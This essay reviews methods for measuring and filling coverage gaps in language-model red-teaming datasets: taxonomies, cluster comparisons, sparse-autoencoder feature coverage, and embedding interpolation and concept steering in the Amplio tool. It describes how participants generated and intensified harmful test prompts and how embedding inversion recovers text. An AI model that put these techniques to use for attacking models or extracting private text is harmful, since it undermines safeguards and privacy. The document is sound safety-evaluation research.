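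The drawback is that each added parameter multiplies the number of cells. Three parameters with ten values each make 1,000 cells, and filling each with 20 conversations would take 20,000 conversations, more than twice as many as in *STAR*. People can also keep only so many instructions in mind, so Weidinger and colleagues stopped at five parameters and combined at most two demographic labels. They add that the template may hinder experts, who could use it as a source of ideas instead.

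The wording of the instructions also matters. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then had a language model attack five others 22,500 times in total, using the same attack method with 45 different sets of instructions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named a broad area of harm or one very specific harm than when they named a subcategory, which is about as detailed as many grids get. Success rates were also higher when the instructions included examples of harm, and lower when they included explicit definitions.

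The attackers in this experiment were programs, and the researchers measured how often attacks succeeded, not how broad their coverage was. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would respond to a template like the one in *STAR*. But it supports Feffer and colleagues' view that risk coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery", because instructions limit which harms an exercise can find.

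### Comparing clusters with another dataset

The second kind of reference set is another dataset, preferably a larger or broader one. The team embeds the texts from both datasets, clusters them together and counts how many texts in each cluster come from each dataset. A cluster with many texts from the reference and few from the team's own set is a gap. A reference set of real conversations can include problems that no taxonomy lists.

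Weidinger and colleagues made such a comparison by pooling samples of up to 4,000 dialogues from *STAR*, an Anthropic red-teaming dataset, a public exercise at the hacker conference DEF CON, and real conversations in which users had flagged the model's behaviour as undesired. They sorted the dialogues into 20 clusters and published the counts. Three clusters (advice and recommendations, software and image analysis, and cases where the model couldn't respond) hold about half of the flagged conversations. The last column of the table gives the share of each dataset in those three clusters. All the figures in the table are calculated directly from the published counts.

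| Dialogues from | Clusters with at least 1 | Clusters with at least 20 | Share in its own three largest clusters | Share in the three clusters that users flagged often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 20 | 15 | 52% | 0.6% |
| DEF CON | 20 | 17 | 43% | 0.7% |
| *STAR* | 18 | 15 | 56% | 1.3% |
| Users' flags | 20 | 19 | 55% | 49% |

If one dialogue is enough for a cluster to count as covered, the Anthropic set has full coverage, although two clusters contain only one dialogue each from it. With a minimum of 20 dialogues, its coverage falls to 0.75, the same as for *STAR*. Reports of coverage by cluster should therefore include the minimum used.

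*STAR*'s dialogues were no more evenly spread over subjects than those of the other two exercises. Over half are in the clusters on gender and race bias, racism, and medicine, all subjects its instructions named. Weidinger and colleagues claim "improved coverage of the risk surface" in their abstract, but in their discussion they conclude more cautiously that open-ended instructions didn't give broader coverage than structured ones. They say the template's advantage is deliberate control over where people look. The counts fit the discussion better than the abstract. But the exercises differed in their target models, participants and dates, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

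A reference from outside red teaming can reveal gaps that all three exercises share. In the last column, about half of the flagged conversations are in clusters that the exercises almost ignored. Some of these gaps are harmless. Users may flag bad advice or broken code that has nothing to do with safety, and participants in *STAR* couldn't upload files, which partly explains why it has no dialogues in the cluster on software and image analysis. But the researchers say that red teaming needs more work to cover real-world failures, and someone should read at least a sample from the neglected clusters before dismissing them.

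Clusters are a rough unit for this purpose. Weidinger and colleagues computed theirs from positions on a UMAP map, with all the distortions that this involves, and they warn that differences in writing style may have affected the embeddings. Clusters also overlap. Bennion and colleagues, who pooled five safety datasets, report an average silhouette score of 0.472. This score compares $a$, a prompt's average distance to the others in its cluster, with $b$, its average distance to the prompts in the nearest other cluster:

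$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0 means the prompt is on the border between two clusters. At 0.472, a typical prompt is a little over half as far from its own cluster as from the next one. Bennion and colleagues consider this clear separation, but many prompts could still be near a border, where a small change in the method could move them to a different cluster.

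### Feature Activation Coverage

A cluster can also look covered when an idea within it is missing. If a dataset's titles on text entry are all about typing with a thumb, the cluster counts as covered, even though the dataset has nothing on sign-language keyboards.

Features can be more specific than clusters, because a text belongs to only one cluster but can have several features. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage using the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its measure, Feature Activation Coverage, is the share of relevant features in a reference set that also appear in the dataset.

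They trained their SAE on the internal activations of a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, taken halfway through its layers. This SAE has 65,536 features, over six times as many as the one that Yeh and colleagues trained, and it gives a strength for every feature at every token, which is a word or part of a word. The strength of feature $i$ in a whole text $x$ is its highest strength at any token $t$:

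$$g_i(x)=\max_t Z_i(x,t)$$

The feature is active in the text if this strength is above a threshold $\delta$, and a dataset covers the feature if it is active in at least one of its texts.

Most features are irrelevant to any given task. One in this SAE, for example, responds only to the word "According". To find the relevant ones, the researchers collected the ten passages that activate each feature most strongly, then had GPT-4o mini summarise what the passages have in common and rate how relevant that is to the task. Two human annotators checked a sample of the features the model had selected for detecting toxic requests. They agreed that 84% were relevant and 5% were not, and the rest were unclear or in dispute.

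Let $F_{ref}$ be the relevant features that are active somewhere in the reference set and $F_{data}$ the relevant features that are active somewhere in the dataset. Then

$$\text{FAC}=\frac{|F_{data}\cap F_{ref}|}{|F_{ref}|}\qquad\qquad F_{miss}=F_{ref}\setminus F_{data}$$

For example, if a reference set of conference titles has 40 relevant features and a smaller dataset has 28 of them, coverage is 28/40, or 0.70. The other 12 features, perhaps including "Sign Language" and "Board Games", form the missing-feature set $F_{miss}$ and are the gaps to fill.

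Li and colleagues' own formula divides the number of relevant features in the dataset by the number in the reference set, without accounting for overlap. The two formulas agree when every relevant feature in the dataset is also in the reference set. If the dataset had five relevant features that the reference set lacks, in addition to the 28 shared ones, the simpler formula would give 33/40, or about 0.83, even though the same 12 reference features would still be missing.

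The threshold $\delta$ considerably affects measured coverage. Suppose a dataset has only three titles related to sign language, and the feature for sign language has strengths of 0, 0.3 and 1.4 in them. The dataset covers the feature if $\delta$ is 0 or 1, but not if it is 2. In Li and colleagues' toxicity experiment, raising $\delta$ from 0 to 1 reduced the coverage of one generated dataset from 81.8% to 45.8%. So two coverage figures are comparable only if they use the same threshold, SAE and reference set.

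Li and colleagues counted a feature as covered once it was active in a single text. When they instead weighted features by how often or how strongly they were active, they got detectors of almost the same quality. For a test set, though, one prompt per feature is too few, since the target model may refuse that prompt and fail on another with the same feature.

### Generating texts for the missing features

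Each feature comes with a written summary, so a language model can write texts for it. Li and colleagues first give the model the summary of a missing feature, have it write a few candidate texts, and use the SAE to measure how strongly each one activates the feature. They keep the strongest and the weakest as a contrasting pair, then show the model this pair along with the summary and ask for more texts.

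For the missing "Sign Language" feature, the first step might produce "Designing a Keyboard for Sign-Language Users" with a strength of 2.1 and "Making Text Entry Accessible to Everyone" with a strength of 0.2. (The titles and strengths are invented.) The summary alone doesn't specify how directly the title should deal with sign language, so the pair helps by showing the model that a general title on accessibility isn't enough.

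Li and colleagues then use the SAE to filter the new texts. They discard any in which the feature's strength doesn't exceed the threshold, rank the rest by strength and keep the top-ranked ones. In the toxicity experiment, at a threshold of 0, the two-step method covered 81.8% of its target features, compared with 69.6% when the model worked from the summary alone.

The filter is useful because it checks each text for the concept it was supposed to add, which *Rainbow Teaming* doesn't do for its cells. But the same SAE is used to define the gap and to check whether a text has filled it. A text could pass the filter because a stray word activates the feature, even if the text isn't about the subject, so a person still needs to read the texts that pass.

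### What higher coverage did for a toxicity detector

Li and colleagues tested the method on training data for four tasks. The task closest to red teaming was detecting toxic requests. Their reference set was 8,637 examples from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which includes harmless requests and red-teaming prompts. The starting dataset lacked 214 of the relevant features, and after filtering, the researchers added 200 generated texts to fill these gaps. They tested the detector on 2,853 real user queries, 7.33% of them toxic.

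Their score, AUPRC, is the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged queries that are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic queries that the detector flags. A stricter detector usually gains precision and loses recall, and AUPRC summarises this trade-off over all levels of strictness. A perfect detector scores 100%, while one that guesses at random scores about 7% here because about 7% of the queries are toxic.

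| What the researchers generated texts for | AUPRC (%) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 38.97 |
| Thinly covered clusters of embeddings | 45.57 |
| SAE features chosen at random | 50.61 |
| Missing SAE features | 62.60 |

The score rose from 38.97 to 62.60, while the best of seven other generation methods reached 58.83 with the same number of texts. The comparison with clusters mostly supports using features as the unit, because even features chosen at random did better than targeted clusters. Choosing the missing features added another 12 points. However, Li and colleagues designed the cluster method themselves as a point of comparison, and a more carefully tuned version might do better.

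Coverage also correlated closely with performance across whole training datasets, with $r=0.95$ on one task and between 0.72 and 0.88 on the other three. The main comparison has only eight generation methods, including Li and colleagues' own, which is designed for high coverage. If each correlation was calculated from about that many datasets, a few of them could change it considerably.

A better test is to change the coverage deliberately. The researchers generated texts for only some of the missing features and trained only the detector's last layer, so the resulting scores are lower than those in the table and not comparable with the 62.60.

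| Share of missing features used | AUPRC (%) |
|---|---|
| 30% | 45.60 |
| 60% | 46.62 |
| 100% | 49.12 |

Using more features usually means adding more texts, which alone could explain the improvement. So the researchers ran the experiment twice, once with one text per feature and once with a fixed total of 200 texts. The score rose with coverage both times, and at a given level of coverage the extra texts helped only a little. This is good evidence that coverage itself matters, but the gain is modest. The baseline is listed as 38.97 in this setting too, so the first 30% of the features added over six points and the remaining 70% added three and a half.

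General measures of diversity were much poorer guides. Measures of how widely the embeddings are spread correlated weakly and inconsistently with the detector's score. Some measures of words and grammar had stronger but negative correlations, about −0.58 for the share of distinct words and about −0.66 for the variety of neighbouring parts of speech, so datasets with more varied wording and sentence structure tended to produce worse detectors. One word measure, which rewards an even spread over common word pairs, had a positive correlation of about 0.57. A team that tried to fill gaps by maximising general diversity could easily have added variety that didn't help.

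The method also tolerates some mistakes in the labels. When the researchers reversed 20% of the relevance ratings, the score fell from 62.60 to 59.69, still above all seven other methods.

### From training data to test prompts

All these results concern training data for a detector, so applying them to red-teaming prompts is an inference. A detector improves when its training data include kinds of toxic request it hadn't seen, whereas a test prompt is useful because the target model may fail on it. Filling 12 missing features would give a red teamer 12 new kinds of prompt to try, but the target model might respond safely to all of them. To test the inference, someone would have to fill the missing features in a red-teaming dataset and count how many new failures the added prompts reveal, compared with the same number of prompts chosen another way.

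*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) uses SAE features to measure the coverage of ten benchmarks, with the SAE's whole list of concepts as the reference set. All ten benchmarks lacked the same 314 concepts, about 1% of the list, and nine of the ten each lacked at least 30%. Many of these gaps don't matter, because the list includes concepts that few people think a benchmark must test, such as English Premier League football (which was among the best covered). The researchers therefore also looked for missing concepts that seemed central to each benchmark's purpose. They show that the measurement is practical for test sets, but not that filling the gaps exposes more failures.

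An SAE may also be better at representing what a prompt is about than how a conversation develops. Li and colleagues found only small gains on mathematics and programming, and suggest that features from a single layer are too simple for tasks with many steps of reasoning. Such features may also be too simple for attacks that unfold over many turns, like the conversations in *STAR*.

### What the reference set also lacks

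None of these methods can find a subject that is missing from both the dataset and the reference set, so coverage can be 1.00 even when such a subject exists. An SAE may also lack a feature for a concept that hardly occurs in its training data, which for Li and colleagues was about 711,000 queries. The choice of model matters too, since the three models they compared differed in which toxicity-related features were present or missing.

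Taxonomies usually include an "other" category for prompts that fit nowhere else, but it works only if the labeller uses it. Bennion and colleagues had a language model name their clusters and told it to label anything outside their taxonomy as "Other", but it never used that label. The clusters may all have fitted the taxonomy, or the model may have forced a poor fit, and we can't tell which from the labels alone. A person could check by reading the prompts farthest from the centre of each cluster.

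Using several reference sets helps more when they come from different sources. A taxonomy written by a safety team and a dataset collected under that taxonomy probably have the same blind spots. The user-flagged conversations in *STAR* were more informative because they came from outside red teaming. For a small dataset, it is reasonable to start with a taxonomy, which takes an afternoon, then compare clusters with real conversations if any are available, and then use SAE features to find gaps within categories that already look full. Li and colleagues needed over four hours on four high-end processors to train their SAE, but a team can reuse an SAE for many datasets.

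A team can also record what its reference set leaves out. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) checks whether each surveyed benchmark lists the risks it doesn't cover, including unforeseen ones. For a red-teaming dataset, such a statement might name the reference set, its date, the threshold or minimum count, and any languages, uses or groups of people that nobody tried to include.

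## Generating prompts between two existing ones

Once red teamers have found a thinly covered area, they need new prompts to put in it. Interpolation makes these from two existing sentences, by calculating embeddings that lie between theirs and turning the results into text. Yeh and colleagues built it into Amplio as follows:

1. The user clicks on a parent sentence. Its embedding is $s$.
2. The user clicks elsewhere on the map, and Amplio draws an arrow from the parent to the sentence nearest the click. It also suggests the 20 nearest neighbours of the arrowhead. The user can keep the first sentence, pick one of the 20, search the dataset for another or type in a new one. The embedding of the chosen sentence is $e$.
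3. The user sets the number of new sentences, $n$, which can be up to ten.
4. Amplio calculates $n$ evenly spaced points on the straight line from $s$ to $e$ and scales each one to a length of 1.
5. A program called Vec2Text turns each point into text.
6. GPT-4o mini corrects the grammar.

Ten sentences take about eight seconds. The points in step 4 come from linear interpolation:

$$v_i=s+\alpha_i(e-s),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{i}{n+1}$$

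The difference $e-s$ is the step from the first sentence to the second, and $\alpha_i$ is the fraction of that step to take. If $n$ is 3, the fractions are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, so the first child should be the most similar to the first sentence and the last child the most similar to the second.

In one example, Yeh and colleagues interpolate from the title about cards and ethics to one that begins "Footprints of Travel", about games for tourists at cultural sites. A quarter of the way along, the new title includes the phrase "Exploring Cultural Experiences in the Process of Using Cartography". Cartography is a fair link between charts and travel. At 63% of the way, the title includes "Carded Footprints in Cultural Tourism", which combines words from both original titles but doesn't describe a recognisable research topic.

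### Even steps on the line, uneven steps in meaning

An example with two numbers per text shows a small side effect of scaling the points to a length of 1. Let $s$ be (1, 0) and $e$ be (0, 1), which are 90 degrees apart. At $\alpha=0.25$ the formula gives (0.75, 0.25). This point has length $\sqrt{0.75^2+0.25^2}$, or about 0.79, and dividing both numbers by that length gives about (0.949, 0.316).

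| $\alpha$ | Point on the line | Scaled to length 1 | Angle from $s$ | Angle with even steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.949, 0.316) | 18.4° | 22.5° |
| 0.50 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.707, 0.707) | 45.0° | 45.0° |
| 0.75 | (0.25, 0.75) | (0.316, 0.949) | 71.6° | 67.5° |

Cosine similarity depends only on angles, so the angles determine how much the new sentences differ in meaning. The steps next to the two original sentences are 18.4 degrees, and the two middle steps are 26.6 degrees. The new points are therefore closer together near the originals and farther apart in the middle, where the user presumably wants the most variety.

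The effect is much weaker for sentences that are closer together. Two sentences with a cosine similarity of 0.5 are 60 degrees apart, and the first of three points is then 13.9 degrees from the parent instead of 15. A different formula, spherical interpolation, gives exactly even steps. With $\theta$ as the angle between the two sentences, it is

$$v=\frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,s+\frac{\sin(\alpha\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,e$$

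Amplio could adopt it with a one-line change, but the improvement would be slight compared with the problems in turning the points into text.

### SMOTE and mixup

The idea of making new data between existing examples comes from work on classifiers. SMOTE, which Chawla and colleagues published in 2002, helps when one class has too few examples. It picks an example from that class and one of its close neighbours in the same class, then adds a new point at a random position between them. Mixup, from 2018, blends any two examples, even from different classes, and blends their labels in the same proportion.

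*A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (2021) notes that because SMOTE stays between close neighbours of one class, the new example is likely to belong to that class but can't be very novel. *SMOTExT* (2025), which applies SMOTE to text embeddings, also relies on the assumption that points between two members of a class usually stay in the class. This matters in red teaming because a sentence between two harmful prompts may be harmless. Amplio doesn't restrict the choice to neighbours, so each time its users choose a second sentence, they have to trade off the new prompt's novelty against the likelihood that it stays harmful.

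A classifier can train directly on the interpolated numbers that SMOTE and mixup produce, but a red teamer needs a readable sentence to send to the target model.

### Vec2Text's guess-and-correct loop

Turning an embedding back into text is called embedding inversion. Vec2Text, which Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, began as a demonstration of a privacy risk. Companies often store embeddings with outside services in the belief that nobody can read them, and the researchers showed that someone with access to the embeddings could recover much of the text. (A red team with sensitive prompts should therefore protect the embeddings as carefully as the prompts.)

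If $\phi$ is the embedding model and $v$ the target embedding, the task is to find the text whose own embedding is most similar to $v$:

$$\hat{x}=\arg\max_{x}\,\cos(\phi(x),\,v)$$

Vec2Text can't try every possible text, so it starts with a guess and improves it. One neural network writes the first guess from the target embedding alone. Vec2Text embeds this guess, and a second network writes a corrected version using the guess's text, its embedding, the target embedding and the difference between the two embeddings. Vec2Text then repeats the correction step on the new version.

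The paper's example is a sentence about the German glass artist Nabo Gass, born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954. The first guess had the right name but the wrong date and town, and described him only as an artist. Its similarity to the target was 0.85. The second version had the right month, year and profession, the third was missing only a comma, and the fourth was exact, with a similarity of 1.00.

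Re-embedding each guess is essential. After 50 rounds, Vec2Text had recovered 52.0% of test sentences exactly, while a version that corrected its guesses without embedding them recovered 4.2%. Accuracy improves further with beam search, which keeps several versions in each round and continues with those closest to the target. This table gives the share of texts that Morris and colleagues recovered exactly in their main tests:

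| Embedding model | Average length in tokens | First guess | 50 rounds | 50 rounds with beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, as in Amplio | 32 | 0% | 40.6% | 92.0% |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | 32 | 0% | 14.8% | 60.9% |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | 81 | 0.6% | 3.4% | 8.0% |

Most conference titles and one-line questions fit into 32 tokens, but a prompt that sets up a detailed scenario over several paragraphs does not. Interpolating between two such prompts would probably lose most of each scenario.

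The 92% also depends on a long search, which is hardly practical in an interactive tool. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained their own versions of Vec2Text and allowed only five rounds without beam search. They recovered 11.1% of short general instructions (60 to 80 characters) exactly from GTR-base embeddings. Their training and test texts differ from those of Morris and colleagues, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but a quick inversion is evidently much less exact than 92%. The recovered text is still close in meaning to the original. Instructions and other prose scored above 87 out of 100 on BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts in context. A near-paraphrase is often good enough for augmentation, which doesn't require the original sentence.

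### What later inversion methods improve

Newer embedding models appear to preserve more of the wording. With the same five rounds, Elaasar and Lopes recovered 24.5% of the general instructions from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and 18.5% from Mistral's model. But they had to train a new pair of networks for each embedding model, which took between 32 and 62 hours on five processors.

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025) avoid this in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*. Their method, ZSinvert, has an ordinary language model propose the next words of a sentence and keeps the continuations whose embeddings are closest to the target. It then prompts the model for sentences similar to the best result and searches again. Finally, a separately trained model combines the candidates into a reconstruction. The same procedure works with any embedding model. It is less exact than Vec2Text, with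 a word-overlap score of about 54 out of 100 for GTR embeddings. In the main test, it took 90 seconds per text.

*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two further methods. ALGEN trains a text generator for one embedding model and learns a linear conversion from other models' embeddings. Zero2Text needs no training beforehand, because a language model proposes candidate sentences and the method learns the conversion while it runs. Methods like these could let a tool such as Amplio switch to a better embedding model without days of training, but they would have to be fast enough for interactive use.

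Storing more numbers per text gives the largest gain in accuracy. *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* (Pathak, Jain and Berg, 2026) adapted two small language models to encode a text and write it out again. The more accurate model represents a text as 256 lists of 896 numbers, while GTR-base uses a single list of 768. In a test with documents of up to 1,024 tokens, it reproduced up to 97% of them word for word.

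### Points that no sentence produced

All these accuracy figures are for embeddings of real texts, where a perfect answer exists and a similarity of 1.00 confirms that the program has found it. The point halfway between two titles didn't come from a text, and there may be no sentence whose embedding matches it. Vec2Text can only look for a text whose embedding is nearby, and there is no original to compare the result with.

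*Natural Language Multitasking* (2018), which predates Vec2Text, examines what lies between two sentences in representation space. It reports that the representations of real sentences form clusters and that not all points between them correspond to correct English. Some of its interpolated sentences contained non-words.

A test with noise gives some idea of how well Vec2Text works away from real embeddings. When Morris and colleagues added a random amount, typically about 0.01, to every number in an embedding, the overlap in wording between the original texts and their reconstructions fell to 13% of its previous level. For an embedding with 768 numbers and a vector length of 1, that much noise leaves a cosine similarity of about 0.96 with the original. The midpoint between two sentences with a similarity of 0.5 is much farther out, with a similarity of only 0.87 to each. The comparison is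 rough, because interpolation moves towards another real sentence and noise moves in a random direction, but it suggests that Vec2Text is unreliable at the distances where interpolation often operates.

ZSinvert may be a better choice here, since Zhang and colleagues found that it remained effective at the same noise level. However, it would make sense to skip its final correction step. For GTR embeddings, that step brought the wording closer to the original text but lowered the similarity to the target from about 94 to 87 out of 100, and an interpolated point has no original wording to recover.

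Even a nearly perfect decoder may not produce a good blend. When Pathak and colleagues decoded the average of two texts' representations, the result was often readable but "usually not a meaningful semantic average". It tended to have the sentence structure of one or both originals, with names, actions or clauses swapped between them. *Educating Text Autoencoders* (2019) reports similar trouble with dissimilar sentences, where the results changed gradually in topic and syntax but often didn't make sense.

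These systems learn to reproduce wording, whereas GTR-base learns to place similar meanings together, so its midpoints may be somewhat better. Still, the results cast doubt on whether more accurate inversion alone would fix interpolation. It would probably produce cleaner sentences, but they wouldn't combine the two prompts they come from any more sensibly.

### How red teamers used interpolation

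The 18 red teamers in the study by Yeh and colleagues each had about eight minutes with the method. Sixteen chose their second sentences from Amplio's suggestions, one typed only their own, and one did both. Four said they were surprised by how useful the method was.

One participant liked blending two topics and choosing how much of each to use. They combined a question about state income tax with one about giving alcohol to a dog. Two thirds of the way along, the new sentence kept the word "state" but didn't mention tax, and it asked whether the reader should first learn about responsible pet care. Yeh and colleagues present this as a successful blend, but it is a weak red-teaming prompt because it lost one of the subjects and most of the harmful intent. GPT-4o mini may have softened the prompt while correcting its grammar, which would be a reason to keep the uncorrected text for comparison.

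Another participant interpolated between opposed opinions, a crude complaint about a US president's age and a sentence they typed in praising him. At $\alpha = 0.25$ the result was still critical, and at $\alpha = 0.75$ it was favourable and dismissed his age as a concern. The same person thought interpolation could grade severity, by starting from an extreme prompt and producing milder versions until some were borderline. Graded prompts could help locate the point at which a target model starts to refuse. But $\alpha$ measures position between two embeddings, and nobody has shown that severity changes steadily with it. In the president example, the sentence at 0.25 had already lost the crude language and gained a new criticism, that he had achieved little in office.

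Three participants interpolated between nearby sentences on the same subject, much as SMOTE does, and got more nuanced variations. Another tried pairs from across the map to explore the data and called it "a pretty useful discovery exercise."

### Where it went wrong

Seven participants got results that didn't match their intent. One had combined a request about stolen credit card numbers with a question about a politician. At $\alpha=0.17$, the output should have been mostly about the first subject, but it contained both questions in full, one after the other. "It doesn't really make a point," the participant said. Four others had similar complaints.

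Joining two sentences is a reasonable solution for Vec2Text, because a text that contains both questions probably has an embedding somewhere between theirs. The formula does not require the two subjects to be related.

Five participants found it hard to choose a second sentence. One said, "I have no notion of where should I be interpolating to." The 20 suggestions are of limited help because they are neighbours of the place the user has already clicked. The new dots also often landed away from the arrow, which probably made the choice harder.

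Yeh and colleagues suspect that some of the bad results are artifacts of the inversion, but they see the larger problem as a mismatch between what users expect and what the method does. That is only partly convincing, because explaining the method better would make the results less surprising without improving the sentences. The users expected a smooth transition from one meaning to another, and the midpoints that Pathak and colleagues decoded suggest that a straight line through embeddings often can't provide one.

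### Interpolating towards a category

One participant suggested interpolating towards a whole category, which would be easier than picking a single sentence. The simplest way to do this would be to use the average embedding of the category as $e$. For a category of $m$ sentences with embeddings $e_1$ to $e_m$, that is

$$e=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}e_j$$

With this change, a user could move the title about cards towards "accessibility" without reading every title on the subject. However, the average is another point that no sentence produced, and it would probably yield bland text because the details of the individual titles cancel out. Amplio could instead use a different member of the category for each new sentence, which would give more varied results.

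Software can also choose both sentences. In *Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks* (2026), Jayaraman, Fokoue and colleagues do this for mathematics problems. They divide a map of the training data into cells, find cells with only a few examples, and take two examples from opposite sides of each cell. They average the two and have the model they are training turn the average into text. They then give this text and both originals to a larger language model, which writes a new problem.

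With 4,500 generated problems, one model solved 28.2% of the MATH benchmark, compared with 24.0% when the examples came from random starting points. The method also did better in the other comparisons, but Jayaraman and colleagues changed the choice of examples and added interpolation at the same time, so the gain may come mainly from aiming at sparse cells. Because the cells come from a t-SNE map, a red team would do better to find isolated prompts with $r_k$.

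### Letting a language model write the steps between

Yeh and colleagues' other remedy is to ask a language model to fill the gap, without using embeddings. They take the idea from research on stories, where a model receives a first and a last sentence and writes what happens in between. Each new sentence has to fit the ones before and after it.

For the titles about cards and tourism, the model might first write a middle title, such as the invented "Card Games That Teach Museum Visitors About Ethics in Data Displays". It could then write one title between this and the card title, and another between this and the tourism title. A language model can look for a reason to connect the two subjects, which the interpolation formula cannot do. This would address the complaint about joined sentences more directly than better inversion would.

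The user would lose the numerical control, because an instruction to write something "a quarter of the way" has no exact meaning. Embeddings could still provide a check afterwards. A point on the line between two sentences is always more similar to each of them than they are to each other, so a new sentence $c$ should satisfy

$$\cos(c,s)>\cos(s,e)\quad\text{and}\quad\cos(c,e)>\cos(s,e)$$

If the two titles have a similarity of 0.50 and the new one scores 0.72 with the first but 0.41 with the second, the new title is less similar to the second than the first is, so it isn't really between them. Two sentences joined with "and" would probably pass this test, though.

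## Generating prompts by adding and removing concepts

Amplio's concept method needs only the parent sentence, whereas interpolation also needs a second sentence, which several of the red teamers found hard to choose. The user sees a list of themes, moves sliders to add or remove them, and gets up to ten new sentences in about eight seconds.

The themes are the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on sentence embeddings. Yeh and colleagues call them concepts in the tool because they thought users would find that word more intuitive.

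### Where the concepts come from

Yeh and colleagues trained two SAEs, each with 10,000 features. They trained the general one on the embeddings of 7.8 million Wikipedia sentences, and the safety-focused one on 2.8 million prompts and conversation snippets from seven datasets. Three of these datasets are about AI safety, two mix safety with other subjects, and two contain general conversations. Ideally, the training data should resemble the dataset the user wants to augment. For example, the general SAE probably has a feature for cathedrals, but it may not have one for users who claim to be teachers to get an answer.

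Both are gated SAEs. In a standard SAE, the sparsity term penalises the strength of every active feature, so training pushes the strengths below the values that would best rebuild the embedding. A gated SAE determines whether a feature is active separately from estimating its strength, which largely avoids this underestimation. This matters because Amplio uses the strengths to choose which concepts to show.

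The concept vectors come from the decoder. If $W_{dec,j}$ is the column of decoder weights for feature $j$, the concept vector is that column scaled to a length of 1:

$$c_j=\frac{W_{dec,j}}{\|W_{dec,j}\|}$$

Training doesn't name these directions, so Yeh and colleagues gave a small language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, a few texts that strongly activate each feature and had it describe their common theme. They inspected the resulting labels and judged them generally reasonable, but don't report a score for them.

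### Ten concepts and their neighbours

When the user selects a parent sentence, Amplio offers two lists of concepts. The first has the ten most active in the sentence. For the title about cards and ethics, these include "Artificial Intelligence, Technology" and the concepts for playing cards and ethics. The second list is a random sample of the concepts whose vectors are closest to those ten. For the same title, it includes one concept about digital payments and financial services, one about Nvidia's graphics technology and one about Valentine's Day.

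The first list keeps new sentences relevant because the user can only strengthen or weaken concepts already present. The second list introduces new subjects, which may be irrelevant. Its three suggestions are all plausibly linked to the word "card" (payment cards, graphics cards and Valentine's cards), but few people collecting titles on data visualisation would want one about Valentine's Day. Users who want something else can search all 10,000 concepts in a third tab.

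Neither list takes the rest of the dataset into account. Amplio may suggest payment systems even if the dataset already has fifty titles on them, and it may never suggest a concept that the dataset lacks. Feature Activation Coverage, which lists the features missing from a dataset, would be a natural source for a third list.

### Moving an embedding towards a concept

The user gives each chosen concept $c_j$ a weight $w_j$ between −1 and 1, using a slider with a few fixed settings. Amplio adds the weighted concept vectors to the parent's embedding $s$:

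$$s'=s+\sum_j w_j c_j$$

It then scales $s'$ to a length of 1, turns it into text with Vec2Text, and has GPT-4o mini correct the grammar.

Suppose each text is represented by two numbers, with $s$ = (0.6, 0.8), the concept $c$ = (1, 0) and a weight of 0.5. The sum $s + 0.5c$ is (1.1, 0.8), and dividing it by its length, about 1.36, gives (0.809, 0.588). The new point's similarity to the concept is 0.81, up from 0.60 for the parent, and its similarity to the parent is 0.96.

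The point moves much farther when the concept is unrelated to the parent. If all the chosen concepts have a similarity of 0 to the parent and to one another, the similarity between the new point and the parent is

$$\cos(s',s)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sum_j w_j^2}}$$

| Unrelated concepts added | Similarity to the parent |
|---|---|
| One at 0.5 | 0.89 |
| One at 1 | 0.71 |
| One at 1 and two at 0.5 | 0.63 |
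| Two at 1 | 0.58 |

These are large moves, because at a weight of 1 a single concept counts as much as the whole original sentence. In a real sentence, a concept is only one of several that make up the embedding.

Removing a concept raises a separate problem because the user can subtract too much of it. In the first example, the parent's similarity to the concept is 0.6, so a weight of −0.6 removes the concept exactly and leaves a similarity of 0. A weight of −1 gives a similarity of −0.45, and it is unclear what a title with a negative similarity to ethics should be about. Amplio could avoid this with a "remove" button that sets the weight to minus the parent's similarity to the concept.

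When a user requests several sentences, interpolation calculates a separate point for each one. Adding or removing concepts produces only one $s'$, and GPT-4o mini writes variations of the resulting sentence. The variety among ten generated sentences therefore comes mostly from the language model, and an odd word in the first sentence can spread to the other nine.

### From ethics to cardinals

In the paper's example, the user starts with the title "Card-Based Approach to Engage Exploring Ethics in AI for Data Visualization". They set "Ethics, Values, Morality" to −0.5 and "Cardinals, Religious Figures, Sports Teams" to +1. The new title is "Cardinal Cards: An Engaging Card-Based Method for AI-Driven Statistical Data Exploration".

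The subtraction worked, since ethics is gone and the cards, the AI and the data remain. The addition is harder to judge because the label covers both churchmen and sports teams, which have little in common except the word "cardinal", and the new title uses the word in neither sense. The result is passable as a conference title but adds no new subject to the collection.

### What the red teamers liked and disliked

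Fifteen of the 18 red teamers in the study used only the two suggestion lists, and the other three also tried the search. Four participants said the method was an effective way to get a wider range of topics. One liked "carrying over styles of texts from different categories to another." Some participants added a concept unrelated to the parent prompt, such as farming to a prompt about an attack on an airport.

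The participant who liked carrying over styles also used the method to make a prompt more harmful. They took a question about where a colleague lives and added two concepts related to stalking, both at full weight. The result was a question about whether stalkers are required to look through their friends' records. Yeh and colleagues list this among the method's strengths. The edit did add the theme of stalking, but it turned the original request into a confused question, which is probably a weaker test.

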